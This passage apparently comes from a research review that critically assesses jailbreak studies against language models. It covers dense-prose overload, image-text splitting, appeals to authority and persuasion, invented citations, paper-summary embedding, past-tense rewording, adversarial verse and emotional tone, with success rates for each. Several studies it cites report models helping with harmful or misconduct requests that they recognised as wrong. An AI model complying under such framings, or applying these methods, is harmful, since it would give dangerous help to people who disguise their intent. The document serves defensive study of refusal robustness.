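Suppose, hypothetically, that the success rates were 5% for A, 10% for B, 60% for C and 65% for D. Dense prose would then add only five points, with or without the other features. If B were 60% and C were 10%, it would add 55 points. D is the same in both examples, and InfoFlood reports a figure only for D, so its results can't show how much dense prose contributes.

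*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) comes closer to this kind of experiment. It changed one selected feature of a request at a time, producing 116 rewritten requests, and sent the original and rewritten versions to eight models. The largest effect came from turning a request to do something into a question about whether doing it would be acceptable, which raised refusals from 52% to 88%. Part of the increase is unsurprising, since a question about ethics is not really the same request. But the models could still recognise the rewritten requests as misconduct at least 94% of the time. If they recognised the original requests about as reliably, they often helped with things they could tell were wrong. A request can therefore get past a refusal without hiding its harmful purpose, and that hiding is what overload is supposed to explain.

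It is unclear whether longer requests work better because they give the model more to process. Yadav and colleagues found that success peaked when requests were between 190 and 270 words long, but they had told the rewriting model to produce at least 180 words. They therefore had hardly any shorter texts to compare, and can't tell whether 60 words of the same prose would have worked as well. Automatic revision may also affect the results for the longest texts. If revision tends to make a request longer, these will be the ones the model has already refused, and their lower success rate may only mean that those requests were harder.

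### Overload in models that read images

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so an attacker can complicate a request without relying on academic prose. *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2026) describes an attack called INFER, which divides a harmful request between a picture, words printed in the picture and a separate message. The model must follow references between these parts to identify the request. A stronger version, INFER+, adds rules about how to answer and repeats the material many times within the image.

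On GPT-4.1 mini, one of the 2025 models tested, INFER+ succeeded on 82.8% of the requests in one test set and 91.1% in another, while the best rival attack succeeded on 56.4% and 65.0%. The basic version did slightly worse than that rival on both sets. INFER+ combines the basic prompt with the denser one, which probably gives it two chances at each request.

Unlike Yadav's team, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their attack one at a time. Removing the repeated layout lowered the success rate on five open models by 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points. This layout was their most direct attempt to flood the model with information, so removing it should probably have had a larger effect if overload were the main cause. However, the references between image and text remained, and they may have been enough to overload the models without it. Removing the added rules, some of which use role-play or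 persuasion, lowered the rate by 0.1 to 7.0 points.

They also looked for signs of overload inside the models. One of their measurements concerns the first piece of text in the answer. Most refusals start with "I", as in "I'm sorry", so a model that is sure to refuse gives "I" a very high probability. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is:

H = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the probability of each possible first piece of text, and Σ means adding up over all of them. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.06 if a model gives "I" a 99% chance and one alternative a 1% chance, and about 0.67 if the chances are 60% and 40%.

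Complicated prompts produced higher entropy even when the model still refused. Zhang and colleagues then used a program to search for versions of the attack that produced the highest entropy, and these tended to succeed more often. They take this as evidence that the prompts overload the model. But a false persona could also make a model less certain to refuse, so the measurement shows that refusal weakened but doesn't establish overload as the cause.

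In another test, they blocked the flow of information from the printed words in the image to the message, and measured how much less likely the model became to start its refusal:

contribution to refusal = (probability before blocking − probability after) / probability before

If the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, the contribution would be 0.25. The contribution was larger for complicated prompts, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was processing more information. A plainer explanation is that the complicated prompts had the harmful words printed in that part of the image, while the simple prompts left it blank. A model that refuses because of those words would have to get them from that area.

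The tests of defences also fit poorly with the idea that the models had run out of capacity. One defence added an instruction originally written to counter an earlier attack that hid text in images. On one test set, it cut INFER+'s success rate from 74.5% to 12.6% against the open model Qwen3-VL, and from 83.9% to 40.3% against InternVL3.5, another open model. Both models refused far more often even though the instruction gave them slightly more to process, so they evidently had enough capacity left to recognise many of the harmful requests when prompted to look for them.

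### Evidence from newer models

There is no known replication of InfoFlood on later models. This may partly reflect how researchers build benchmarks. *Jailbreak Foundry* points out that a benchmark fixes its list of attacks on a certain date, and later attacks go untested until someone turns the papers into working code. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that the models tested in the original papers on older attacks may have been easier to jailbreak than newer models.

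*JailNewsBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fake news in different languages, includes a "context overload" attack that gives the model excessive background information. The benchmark tests this separately from attacks that use role-play or a research pretext. Context overload succeeded fairly often, but the fake news it produced scored lower for harmfulness, possibly because the extra material made the writing less coherent. InfoFlood's dense prose still earned many top scores, so the two attacks may work differently, or InfoFlood's request for a comprehensive answer may have made up for any loss of coherence.

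The closest evidence on newer models again comes from requests for help with research misconduct. *SciIntBench* (2026) compared requests that stated their purpose openly with requests that disguised it in language researchers use to excuse bad practice. On average, models refused 79.4% of the most open requests and 28.3% of the most disguised ones. Newer models generally refused more often than older ones from the same company, but disguised wording still lowered refusal rates, by amounts that varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused fairly consistently however the request was worded, while GPT-4o, the model on which InfoFlood scored 96%, refused much less often when the purpose was disguised. The benchmark tests disguised purpose rather than dense prose, and most of its requests are less dangerous than those in AdvBench. Still, the results give some reason to think that GPT-4o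 was an unusually easy target for an attack that depends on wording.

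## Does an authoritative tone weaken refusals by itself?

InfoFlood added invented citations to requests along with other changes, so we can't tell from its results whether the citations helped. Most other studies that varied a request's apparent authority more directly report large effects, though few changed authority alone. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language*, Ge, Kirtane and colleagues (2025) varied the scholarly style separately and found that plainer wording worked slightly better.

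Authority framing presents a request as backed by credentials, experts, institutions or cited research. Each kind of backing gives a model different information. Suppose someone asks how to open a locked filing cabinet. "I'm a locksmith" claims a credential, which gives a reason for asking. "A well-known locksmith told me you would help" claims an expert's approval. "A 2019 paper describes the method" cites research, which suggests only that the information exists.

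Lists of persuasion techniques make similar distinctions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) has separate entries for using data and facts, citing specialists, and citing trusted sources that are not specialists, such as major news outlets. It counts all three as acceptable ways to persuade, but it does not accept impersonating an authority. The experiments below mostly vary an expert's approval or cited research. None isolates the effect of users claiming a qualification for themselves.

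### A famous expert and a stranger

The best-controlled evidence comes from *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton School. It tested whether seven principles of persuasion from psychology would make GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, comply more often with two requests. One asked the model to insult the user, and the other asked how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle, the team wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone, then ran each 1,000 times with each request, for a total of 28,000 conversations. A judge model marked whether each answer complied.

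To test the authority principle, the user said that Andrew Ng, a well-known AI developer, had assured them that the model would help. In the control, the same assurance came from Jim Smith, who knew nothing about AI. The experiment therefore varied whether the named person giving the assurance was an expert. The user claimed no credential and cited no research.

"Call Me A Jerk: Persuading AI to Comply with Objectionable Requests" tested whether persuasion made GPT-4o mini more likely to insult the user or explain how to synthesize lidocaine, a regulated drug. In the authority test, the user claimed that someone had said the model would help. When that person was Andrew Ng, described as a world-famous AI developer, rather than someone who knew nothing about AI, compliance rose from 31.9% to 72.4% for the insult and from 4.7% to 95.2% for the drug. Across all seven persuasion principles tested,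 including authority, average compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%.

The control might seem unfair, because mentioning someone ignorant of AI could put the model off. Another part of the experiment makes this unlikely. The control for a different principle, commitment, was simply the bare request, and it got even fewer answers:

| | Insult | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 18.8% | 0.7% |
| Assurance from Jim Smith | 31.9% | 4.7% |
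| Assurance from Andrew Ng | 72.4% | 95.2% |

The famous name raised this model's compliance, but some of the other control versions raised it as much without mentioning an expert. The control for the "liking" principle praised human beings in general, asked for a favour and announced a chemistry question. GPT-4o mini then explained how to make lidocaine 99.9% of the time, more often than it did with Ng's name in the prompt. The control for "social proof" included the claim that only 8% of language models in a study had agreed to insult the user. That figure should have discouraged compliance, yet the model complied 90.4% of the time. Both controls were meant to be neutral. If neutral wording can raise compliance from under 1% to nearly 100%, a large effect from one expert's name is weak evidence that expertise in particular weakens refusals.

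The effects also varied with the request and the model. When Meincke's team added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect of the seven principles fell from 39 percentage points to 28. The effect was much smaller in a pilot that tested the larger GPT-4o on 49 combinations of request and principle. GPT-4o always complied with the control version in 12 combinations and never complied with either version in 10. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%, so the average increase over all 49 was at most about 6 points.

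### Marie Curie and a sister

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then ran a larger experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are among their companies' smaller and cheaper models. The team set all three to reason before answering and asked them how to make six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, for a total of 126,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall, and the authority principle raised it from 25% to 35%.

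A different authority test used a prompt telling the model that it was a chemistry student, with Marie Curie and an unknown woman standing nearby. Curie asked the question in one version, and the unknown woman asked it in the other. Both versions mention Curie, so the test controls for the presence of her name while varying who asks. That makes the authority closer to a credential than to an expert's approval. But the scene is obviously fictional, so the experiment measures authority within a mild role-play.

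The test of another principle, unity, used nearly the same scene without Curie. The models complied 23% of the time when a stranger asked the question and 45% of the time when the student's sister asked. That 22-point increase is more than twice the 10 points that Curie added. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked about one steroid, the sister raised compliance from 6% to 66%. She has no scientific standing, so deference to expertise can't explain her effect. It may matter more that the person asking seems familiar or harmless.

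The newer models were probably harder to persuade than the one in the earlier study, as Knowledge at Wharton also notes. But the fall in the authority effect, from about 65 points to 10, exaggerates the change, because the team replaced the requests and the test of authority as well as the models. They also picked substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain in a pilot. This made an effect easier to detect, but it means the results don't apply to the most dangerous requests, which models may refuse whoever seems to be asking.

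Reasoning did not remove the effect. All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. A model's written reasoning sometimes identified the persuasion attempt, for example as flattery.

### Why one attack scored both 6% and 88%

Zeng and colleagues (2024) automated persuasion attacks in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They use a language model to rewrite a harmful request with one of 40 techniques from social science, and they call the results persuasive adversarial prompts. Only a few of the techniques involve experts or published evidence. The others include logical argument and appeals to what most people do. A high overall success rate is therefore evidence about persuasion in general, not about authority in particular.

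Later teams got very different results with this attack. *The Dark Side of Trust* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of 88% on GPT-4, and *Paper Summary Attack* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 78% on GPT-4o. Neither team got it to work at all on the Claude models they tested. In InfoFlood's comparison, it reached only 6% on GPT-4o with AdvBench requests.

The number of attempts could account for most of this gap. Lin and colleagues allowed 40 attempts per request, and Yang and colleagues allowed 120, using each technique three times. If attempts were independent, the chance per attempt needed to reach 78% in 40 attempts would be

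1 − (1 − 0.78)^(1/40) ≈ 0.037

or just under 4%. A rate of 6% would then be unsurprising if the InfoFlood comparison gave the attack only one attempt per request. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

Scoring probably widened the gap. InfoFlood's strict cut-off favours attacks that ask for a comprehensive answer, which a persuasive rewrite need not do. Lin and colleagues' 78% success rate also doesn't match their reported average score of 3.71. They counted only answers that scored 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and if 78% of answers scored 5, the average had to be at least 4.12. They may have averaged over all the attempts and then counted only the best one for the success rate. The attack's 6% success rate under InfoFlood's conditions doesn't show that GPT-4o had become immune to persuasion.

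### Invented references and real papers

Yang and colleagues also built DarkCite, an attack that varies the research it cites. It adds invented references on the subject of the harmful request and changes the request to one for a summary of them. For example, a question about descaling a kettle would become a request to summarise the methods in a nonexistent paper on limescale.

Given three attempts at each AdvBench request, DarkCite succeeded on 76% of requests to Llama 2, 97% to GPT-3.5 and 83% to GPT-4. The rate on the newer Llama 3 8B was 45%. The reported average for four models, including Claude 3 Haiku, implies a rate of only about 8% on Haiku. All of these models are now out of date. The bare requests never succeeded, but they had one attempt instead of three and did not ask for a summary, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the references.

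Yang and colleagues varied the type of source and found that references to research papers or to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, worked better than references to blog posts or news articles. They attribute this to a bias toward authority. In their published example, though, the invented paper is titled as a full guide to the subject, while the invented social media post only announces a news report. The paper is more authoritative, but it would also contain more of the requested information.

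The most effective type of source also depended on the request. GitHub sources worked particularly well for malware requests, although anyone can post code there and the site has little authority in the usual sense. Yang and colleagues suggest that models respond to the kind of source where similar material appeared in their training data. If so, the effect would come from familiarity and would not require the source to have any authority.

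The Paper Summary Attack, by Lin and colleagues, uses much more text. It puts a harmful question into one part of a section-by-section summary of a real research paper and asks the model to complete that part. The most effective papers were about the safety of language models. Lin and colleagues tried six papers for each of 100 requests and counted a request as a success if any of the six papers led to an answer with the top harmfulness score.

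| Type of paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About defending against jailbreaks | 97% | 43% | 98% |
| About jailbreak attacks | 0% | 92% | 100% |

The 97% is striking because most of the other attacks tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet never worked, and the best of them reached 11%. But authority is a poor explanation for these results, because both rows come from genuine academic papers. Claude answered harmful questions with only one type of paper, and GPT-4o answered more of them with the other type.

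In a preliminary test, the subject of the paper mattered just as much. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time with physics papers and 4.8% of the time with geography papers. On Vicuna, geography papers worked better than physics papers. This variation suggests that models don't simply defer to academic writing. Lin and colleagues compared only types of paper, so their results don't show how well the bare requests, or an equally long extract from a novel, would have worked.

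The researchers also changed how they described the same papers. Llama 3.1 8B became much more vulnerable to papers on attacks when it was told they were about defence, and much less vulnerable to papers on defence when it was told they were about attacks. The scholarship was the same under either description, so the model must have been responding to what the papers seemed to be for. This can't be the whole explanation for every model, because GPT-4o was already more vulnerable to papers on attacks.

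### Scholarly style without the scholarship

Ge and colleagues used research as an argument for the harmful behaviour itself. They collected psychology and sociology papers about the benefits of stereotypes and had a language model write a one-sided summary that named authors and journals. They gave this summary to the model under test and asked it to continue a conversation in a biased way. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 (no bias) to 4 (extreme bias). Its scores agreed closely with human scores in a check on 100 replies.

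| Method, on GPT-4o | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 0 |
| "Do Anything Now" persona | 0.22 |
| Real papers | 1.71 |
| Invented papers | 2.56 |

The last figure looks too high, because GPT-4o's scores for the four kinds of bias in that test were between 2.12 and 2.37, and an average can't be higher than the highest score. Their simple average is 2.25, which is still above the score for real papers. But invented papers did worse than real ones on four of the other five models that Ge and colleagues tested with both, so inventing the research did not generally help.

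The scores also don't isolate the effect of the research, because the prompt cast the model as an agent in favour of stereotypes and included an instruction to show strong and harmful bias in its reply. This makes the method partly a role-play attack, and some of the bias may come from the direct instruction.

The experiment also can't show that scholarly language would get dangerous instructions out of a model, because biased speech is a special case. An argument for the benefits of stereotypes, if accepted, is also a reason to produce them, but a paper on lock design contains no comparable argument for helping a burglar.

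The method failed on Claude and on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, because neither model wrote the one-sided summary. This counts in favour of their safety training, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a finished summary.

Ge and colleagues changed one feature of the summary at a time. Removing either the authors' names or the journals' names made GPT-4o's replies less biased, and more of them scored 0. Rewriting the summary so that schoolchildren could understand it made the replies slightly more biased. None of these changes made much difference on GPT-4o mini. So on GPT-4o, the names contributed somewhat to the bias, but the scholarly tone did not and may even have reduced it. The researchers suggest that scientific writing is harder to understand and so less persuasive, which is nearly the opposite of the information-overload explanation.

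### Belief is not the same as refusal

Some researchers attribute citation-based jailbreaks to models trusting academic sources too much. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tests how citations affect models' factual accuracy. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts containing true or false statements about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The team compared models' answers when each statement had a real or invented citation with their answers when it had none. A judge model, given the right answers, marked the errors.

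Both real and invented citations raised the average error rate of all seven models. The largest increases came when a true statement had an invented citation: 22.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.6 for GPT 5.4 mini and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure to reason under pressure from authority.

But deference should have had the opposite effect on true statements. For example, if a prompt cites a paper for the true statement that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, a model that trusts the paper will agree. If the citation instead makes the model suspicious, it may wrongly deny the statement.

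Invented citations lowered error rates on false statements by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A citation seems to have made these models more likely to reject a statement, whether or not it was true. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more mistakes on false statements with invented citations, which fits deference better, but the increase was at most 4.6 points.

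Khurana and colleagues assigned the invented citations to journals at four levels of prestige and found that prestige had little effect. The highest and lowest error rates among the four levels differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points, depending on the model, and error rates did not rise or fall steadily with prestige. If models had learned to respond to authority as people do, a leading journal should have had more influence than an obscure one. The position of the citation mattered more than prestige. In most of the models, opening a sentence with "According to" and the source was among the formats that caused the most errors.

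None of this measures refusal. The statements were harmless, the models refused fewer than 2% of the prompts, and Khurana and colleagues left those refusals out of their error rates. Believing a source is also different from agreeing to help. A model can accept a locksmith's account of how a lock works and still refuse to help someone break into a neighbour's house. The experiments on research misconduct suggest that a model can also comply without being misled.

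A citation could still affect refusal by changing what the model infers about the user. Someone who cites papers is more likely to be a student or researcher than someone who doesn't, and a model might reasonably take that into account. AuthorityBench tests only whether the model gets the facts right, so it doesn't measure inferences about the purpose of a request.

### Deference, purpose or just more text

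The effect of authority is usually explained as deference that models learned from human writing, in which people often do what experts tell them. Meincke and colleagues add that human raters may have reinforced it by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. The deference explanation fits the effect of Ng's name and the lower bias scores when Ge's team removed authors and journals. It fits less well with the flat results for prestige, the differences between academic fields and the greater influence of a sister. None of these teams changed a model's training data to see whether the effect would disappear.

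Authority may instead work by making a legitimate purpose more plausible. The same papers became more effective on Llama 3.1 8B when Lin and colleagues described them as being about defence. The control prompt that got GPT-4o mini to insult users 90.4% of the time also mentioned a study, and the exam framing that worked on MedGemma involved no expert. If so, the model's behaviour is partly sensible, because a security researcher's request often deserves more help than the same request from a burglar, but anyone can make a request look like research. Apparent purpose explains more of these results than deference to authority does, although none of the experiments tested the two against each other.

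Some of the effect may come from added text of any kind. In the Wharton controls, a few sentences of harmless remarks greatly changed GPT-4o mini's behaviour. Purpose mattered more than length in the MedGemma experiment, but length could matter more in the Paper Summary Attack, which surrounds one question with the summary of an entire paper. Researchers could test this by putting the same question into an equally long summary of a cookery book and again asking the model to fill in the missing part. If the cookery book worked as well as the physics papers, the attack would not need academic authority.

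## What does complexity add, compared with role-play, encoding and other changes of style?

Dense academic prose has one clear advantage over role-play and encoding attacks, which is that it looks like something many honest users write. It is much less certain that the complexity itself also weakens refusal, because researchers have had similar success with changes as small as putting a request in a different tense.

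| | Role-play attack | Encoding attack | Dense academic prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Who is speaking, or in what setting | The alphabet, code or language | Vocabulary, sentence structure and length, often with a research purpose added |
| Can a person still read the harmful request? | Yes | Not without decoding it | Yes, with some effort |
| What the model must be able to do | Follow instructions and keep up a character | Decode the request, and sometimes reply in code | Pick out the question from long technical prose |
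| What a defender might notice | Stock phrases and familiar personas | Text that doesn't look like ordinary language | Length and jargon, which honest experts also use |
| Usual explanation | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation | Information overload |

The table's last row separates the families too neatly, because two of its three explanations could also apply to academic prose. Competing objectives could explain part of its success, since a research purpose gives the model a reason to help. Mismatched generalisation could explain another part, if safety training included few harmful requests in that style. Only overload is specific to complex requests, and it has the weakest evidence of the three.

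The attacks require different abilities. Ciphers can work better on more capable models, but most chat models can already read academic English, so better reading ability should make dense prose little more effective.

The jailbreak families also differ in how easily a defender can notice them. A question in the past tense looks even more ordinary than academic prose.

### A change of tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested rewording harmful requests as questions about the past. The same change turns "How do I get limescale out of my kettle?" into "How did people get limescale out of kettles?", which is about as short and easy to read. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each of the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests 20 times, and a request counted as a success if a judge model found at least one harmful answer.

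The success rate on GPT-4o was 1% for the direct requests and 88% for the past-tense ones. Making 20 attempts per request accounts for some of the increase, but the first attempt alone succeeded on 57% of the requests. A second, stricter judge model put the 20-attempt rate at 65%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two judges put it at 53% and 25%.

If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would have succeeded on practically every request. The actual rate was 88%, so some requests were much harder than others. Attempts succeeded less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content than for fraud and hacking. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the first group contain more words that show they are harmful.

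Information overload can't explain these results, because changing the tense adds no length or jargon. *InfoFlood*, which also uses the past tense, did no better on the same model and test set. Both teams gave their GPT-4 judge the same scoring instructions, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may have used different numbers of attempts.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute their results to mismatched generalisation. To test whether training could stop the attack, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests, then tested it on requests left out of the training data. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the attack still succeeded 24% of the time, and the model refused only 6% of the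 harmless requests. The experiment shows that developers can train a model to resist the past-tense attack, but not why the attack worked, because training on examples of an attack might stop it whatever the cause.

Requests rewritten in the future tense succeeded much less often than those rewritten in the past tense. With 20 attempts, the future tense worked on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and 5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If any departure from the usual wording were enough to get past refusals, the two tenses should have worked about equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may have included more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about the past as history and therefore as more innocent.

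Two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, provide some evidence for the second explanation. Summaries of their reasoning showed that they had identified a past-tense request as possibly harmful, but they often answered anyway because it was about history. A failure to recognise harm therefore can't be the whole explanation. The attack succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview, although many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much.

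The percentages are for models from 2024, all of which newer models have replaced. They still show that a request didn't need to be complex to get past a refusal.

### Verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian that made harmful requests through metaphor. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, 62% of the poems got a harmful answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to all 20 poems, while GPT-5 nano gave none.

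The paper gives no figure for the same requests in prose to compare with the 62%. The results table also labels the poems "top 20", so the team may have selected the most successful ones.

A larger experiment makes a fairer comparison. The researchers used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse, and sent each original and its verse version to every model once. Three judge models voted on each answer.

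| Developer | Plain requests | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

This is strong evidence that verse weakened refusal in many models from 2025, because the plain and verse versions had the same number of attempts and the same judges. It doesn't support the word "universal" in the title, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the plain requests and 0.6% of the poems. The low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic models also suggest that safety training can prevent most of the effect.

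The scoring has weaknesses. The judges could count an answer as harmful because the model went along with the request, even if the answer contained nothing useful. All three judges were also among the 25 models under test. Five human annotators labelled 600 of the answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report that these labels agreed strongly with the judges' labels. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up on Portuguese verse, notes that the original study had not yet passed peer review.

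Verse raised the share of unsafe answers by 35 percentage points, compared with about 20 points (from 20.1% to 39.9%) for a collection of established attacks in MLCommons' own tests. It is hard to say whether verse works better than other jailbreaks, though, because MLCommons used a different scoring system.

A request written in verse can get past a refusal without being long. Bisconti and colleagues published a harmless sample poem about baking in place of the real ones, and it has 44 words, far fewer than InfoFlood's requests. But a short poem can still be hard to interpret, so some kinds of complexity could still be a cause.

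Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may refuse more often because they can't work out the metaphors, much as weaker models can't decode ciphers. The GPT-5 family fits this idea, since verse succeeded 1.5% of the time on GPT-5 nano, 3.7% on GPT-5 mini and 6.1% on GPT-5. Other families show the opposite. For example, verse succeeded 23.3% of the time on OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, and 8.9% on the larger gpt-oss-120b.

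The study also doesn't separate the effect of metaphor from the effects of metre, unusual vocabulary or storytelling. Some of the poems' success could therefore have the same cause as role-play's, since a poem can put a request inside a small fiction. In the follow-up on Portuguese verse, the preferred explanation is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training may not carry over to styles unlike ordinary instructions.

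### Fear, curiosity and politeness

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) changed the emotional tone of 512 harmful requests from three test sets. They used eleven styles, including fearful, flattering, polite and threatening, and tested 16 models, most of them open and many small. They report that the changes raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points.

That figure is misleading as a measure of how well one style works. It appears to count a request as a success if any of the eleven styles worked, while the original wording had only one chance. Eleven neutral paraphrases would have been a better comparison, because some of them might also have succeeded by luck.

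The rates for individual styles are much lower. On HarmBench requests, curiosity had the highest average, at 13.8%, then fear at 13.2% and compassion at 12.2%. The original requests averaged 10.4% across the 16 models, and the other eight styles averaged less. On JailbreakHub requests, the original wording averaged 32.1%, while no style averaged more than 12.8%. A gap that large suggests Panda and Rai calculated the two sets of averages differently, so the small advantage for curiosity and fear is uncertain.

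The order of the styles is more informative than the size of the increases. Threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive requests did worst on HarmBench, at under 3% each. A frightened or curious person may seem less dangerous than someone making threats, which would fit the earlier evidence that apparent purpose affects refusal.

None of the eleven styles was academic. The closest was polite and formal, which came fifth on HarmBench with 7.8%. Fear did better, which suggests that formality isn't especially good at weakening refusal. But a polite request can be short and simple, so we can infer little from this result about dense technical prose.

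Unfamiliar wording explains the poetry results at least as well as complexity does. It also explains why the past tense works, if safety training had few examples of it. But it doesn't easily explain why the past tense works better than the future tense, or why fear works better than threats. The apparent purpose of the request explains those differences better. Complexity could still add something, but none of these studies compared dense prose with verse or the past tense on the same requests.

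### Jailbreaks in real conversations

Attacks designed by researchers may not resemble what people actually send to chatbots. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public collections for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. The collections included ordinary chatbot use and two hacking events where people tried to break the models' safeguards. The researchers measured the complexity of 103,981 of the conversations in twelve ways, including length, vocabulary variety, readability and how predictable the text was to a language model.

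They compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations using Cliff's delta, which measures how often a value from one group is higher than a value from the other:

δ = P(jailbreak scores higher) − P(jailbreak scores lower)

Each probability refers to one jailbreak and one ordinary conversation picked at random. The result is 1 if every jailbreak scores higher than every ordinary conversation, −1 if every jailbreak scores lower, and 0 if neither group tends to score higher. For example, if one group has messages of 10, 20 and 30 words and the other has messages of 5, 15 and 25 words, the first group's message is longer in six of the nine possible pairs and shorter in three, so δ is 6/9 − 3/9, or about 0.33.

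Across 36 comparisons between successful jailbreaks, failed jailbreaks and ordinary conversations, the average δ was 0.016, which is close to no difference. Positive and negative values can cancel out in an average, but 33 of the 36 individual values were also below 0.15 in size, the study's cut-off for a negligible effect.

The largest value was 0.20, for length, which means that the successful jailbreak was longer in about 60% of pairs, ignoring ties. Two other values also passed the cut-off. Successful jailbreaks had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and scored as simpler on a compression measure (−0.16). Both differences may be side effects of length, because longer texts tended to score lower on these measures throughout the sample.

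Creo and colleagues conclude that real jailbreaks are hardly more complex than normal conversation, but the way they identified jailbreaks is a problem. They used automatic scores for toxic language, such as insults and obscenity. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's text scored above 0.5, as a failed jailbreak if only the user's did, and as normal otherwise.

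If someone politely asked for dangerous technical help and got a dry, detailed answer, the request and the answer would probably both score low, and the study would then class the exchange as a normal conversation. InfoFlood's prompts could easily end up in that group too, although it was meant to represent ordinary use. The study could also count someone who swore at a chatbot and got a crude joke back as a successful jailbreaker.

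The results therefore describe conversations with toxic language. They don't measure how often people use dense academic prose to get past refusals, or how well it works. Successful and failed jailbreaks differed only negligibly on every measure, so greater complexity seems to have helped little among openly toxic messages.

Creo and colleagues suggest that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks become in practice, though they acknowledge that researchers could develop more sophisticated attacks that ordinary users then copy. The limit may not apply when a language model rewrites the prompt, as in InfoFlood.

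### Are the answers any use?

An attack can get past a refusal and still produce a poor answer. One study presented the start of GPT-4's answer to a request translated into Scots Gaelic as a success. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the full answers were vague lists of steps with no usable information.

They then tested 37 jailbreaks with 313 harmful requests and scored each answer from 0 to 1 with their own judge. Only two of the jailbreaks averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective included persuasion and PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another model gives a suitable answer.

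A low score could mean that the model refused or that it answered badly, so Souly and colleagues ran two further experiments to tell these apart. One used Dolphin, an open model whose developers had tried to remove its safety training, so refusals would hardly affect its scores. The other gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers. They observed that unusual encodings were often particularly damaging to answer quality.

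Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers. They first made models refuse harmless maths or biology questions, either by instruction or by further training. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers, and checked whether the answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that it loses:

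tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 50%. The 45% excludes refusals, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from the attack's success rate.

Jailbreaks varied widely in how much they reduced a model's accuracy. PAIR lowered one Llama 3.1 model's accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers lowered it little. Attacks that succeeded about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, and larger Llama models didn't generally lose less. To test a model's own safety training, the researchers reworded maths problems so that they mentioned harmful things. PAIR and a related attack then got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks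 lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

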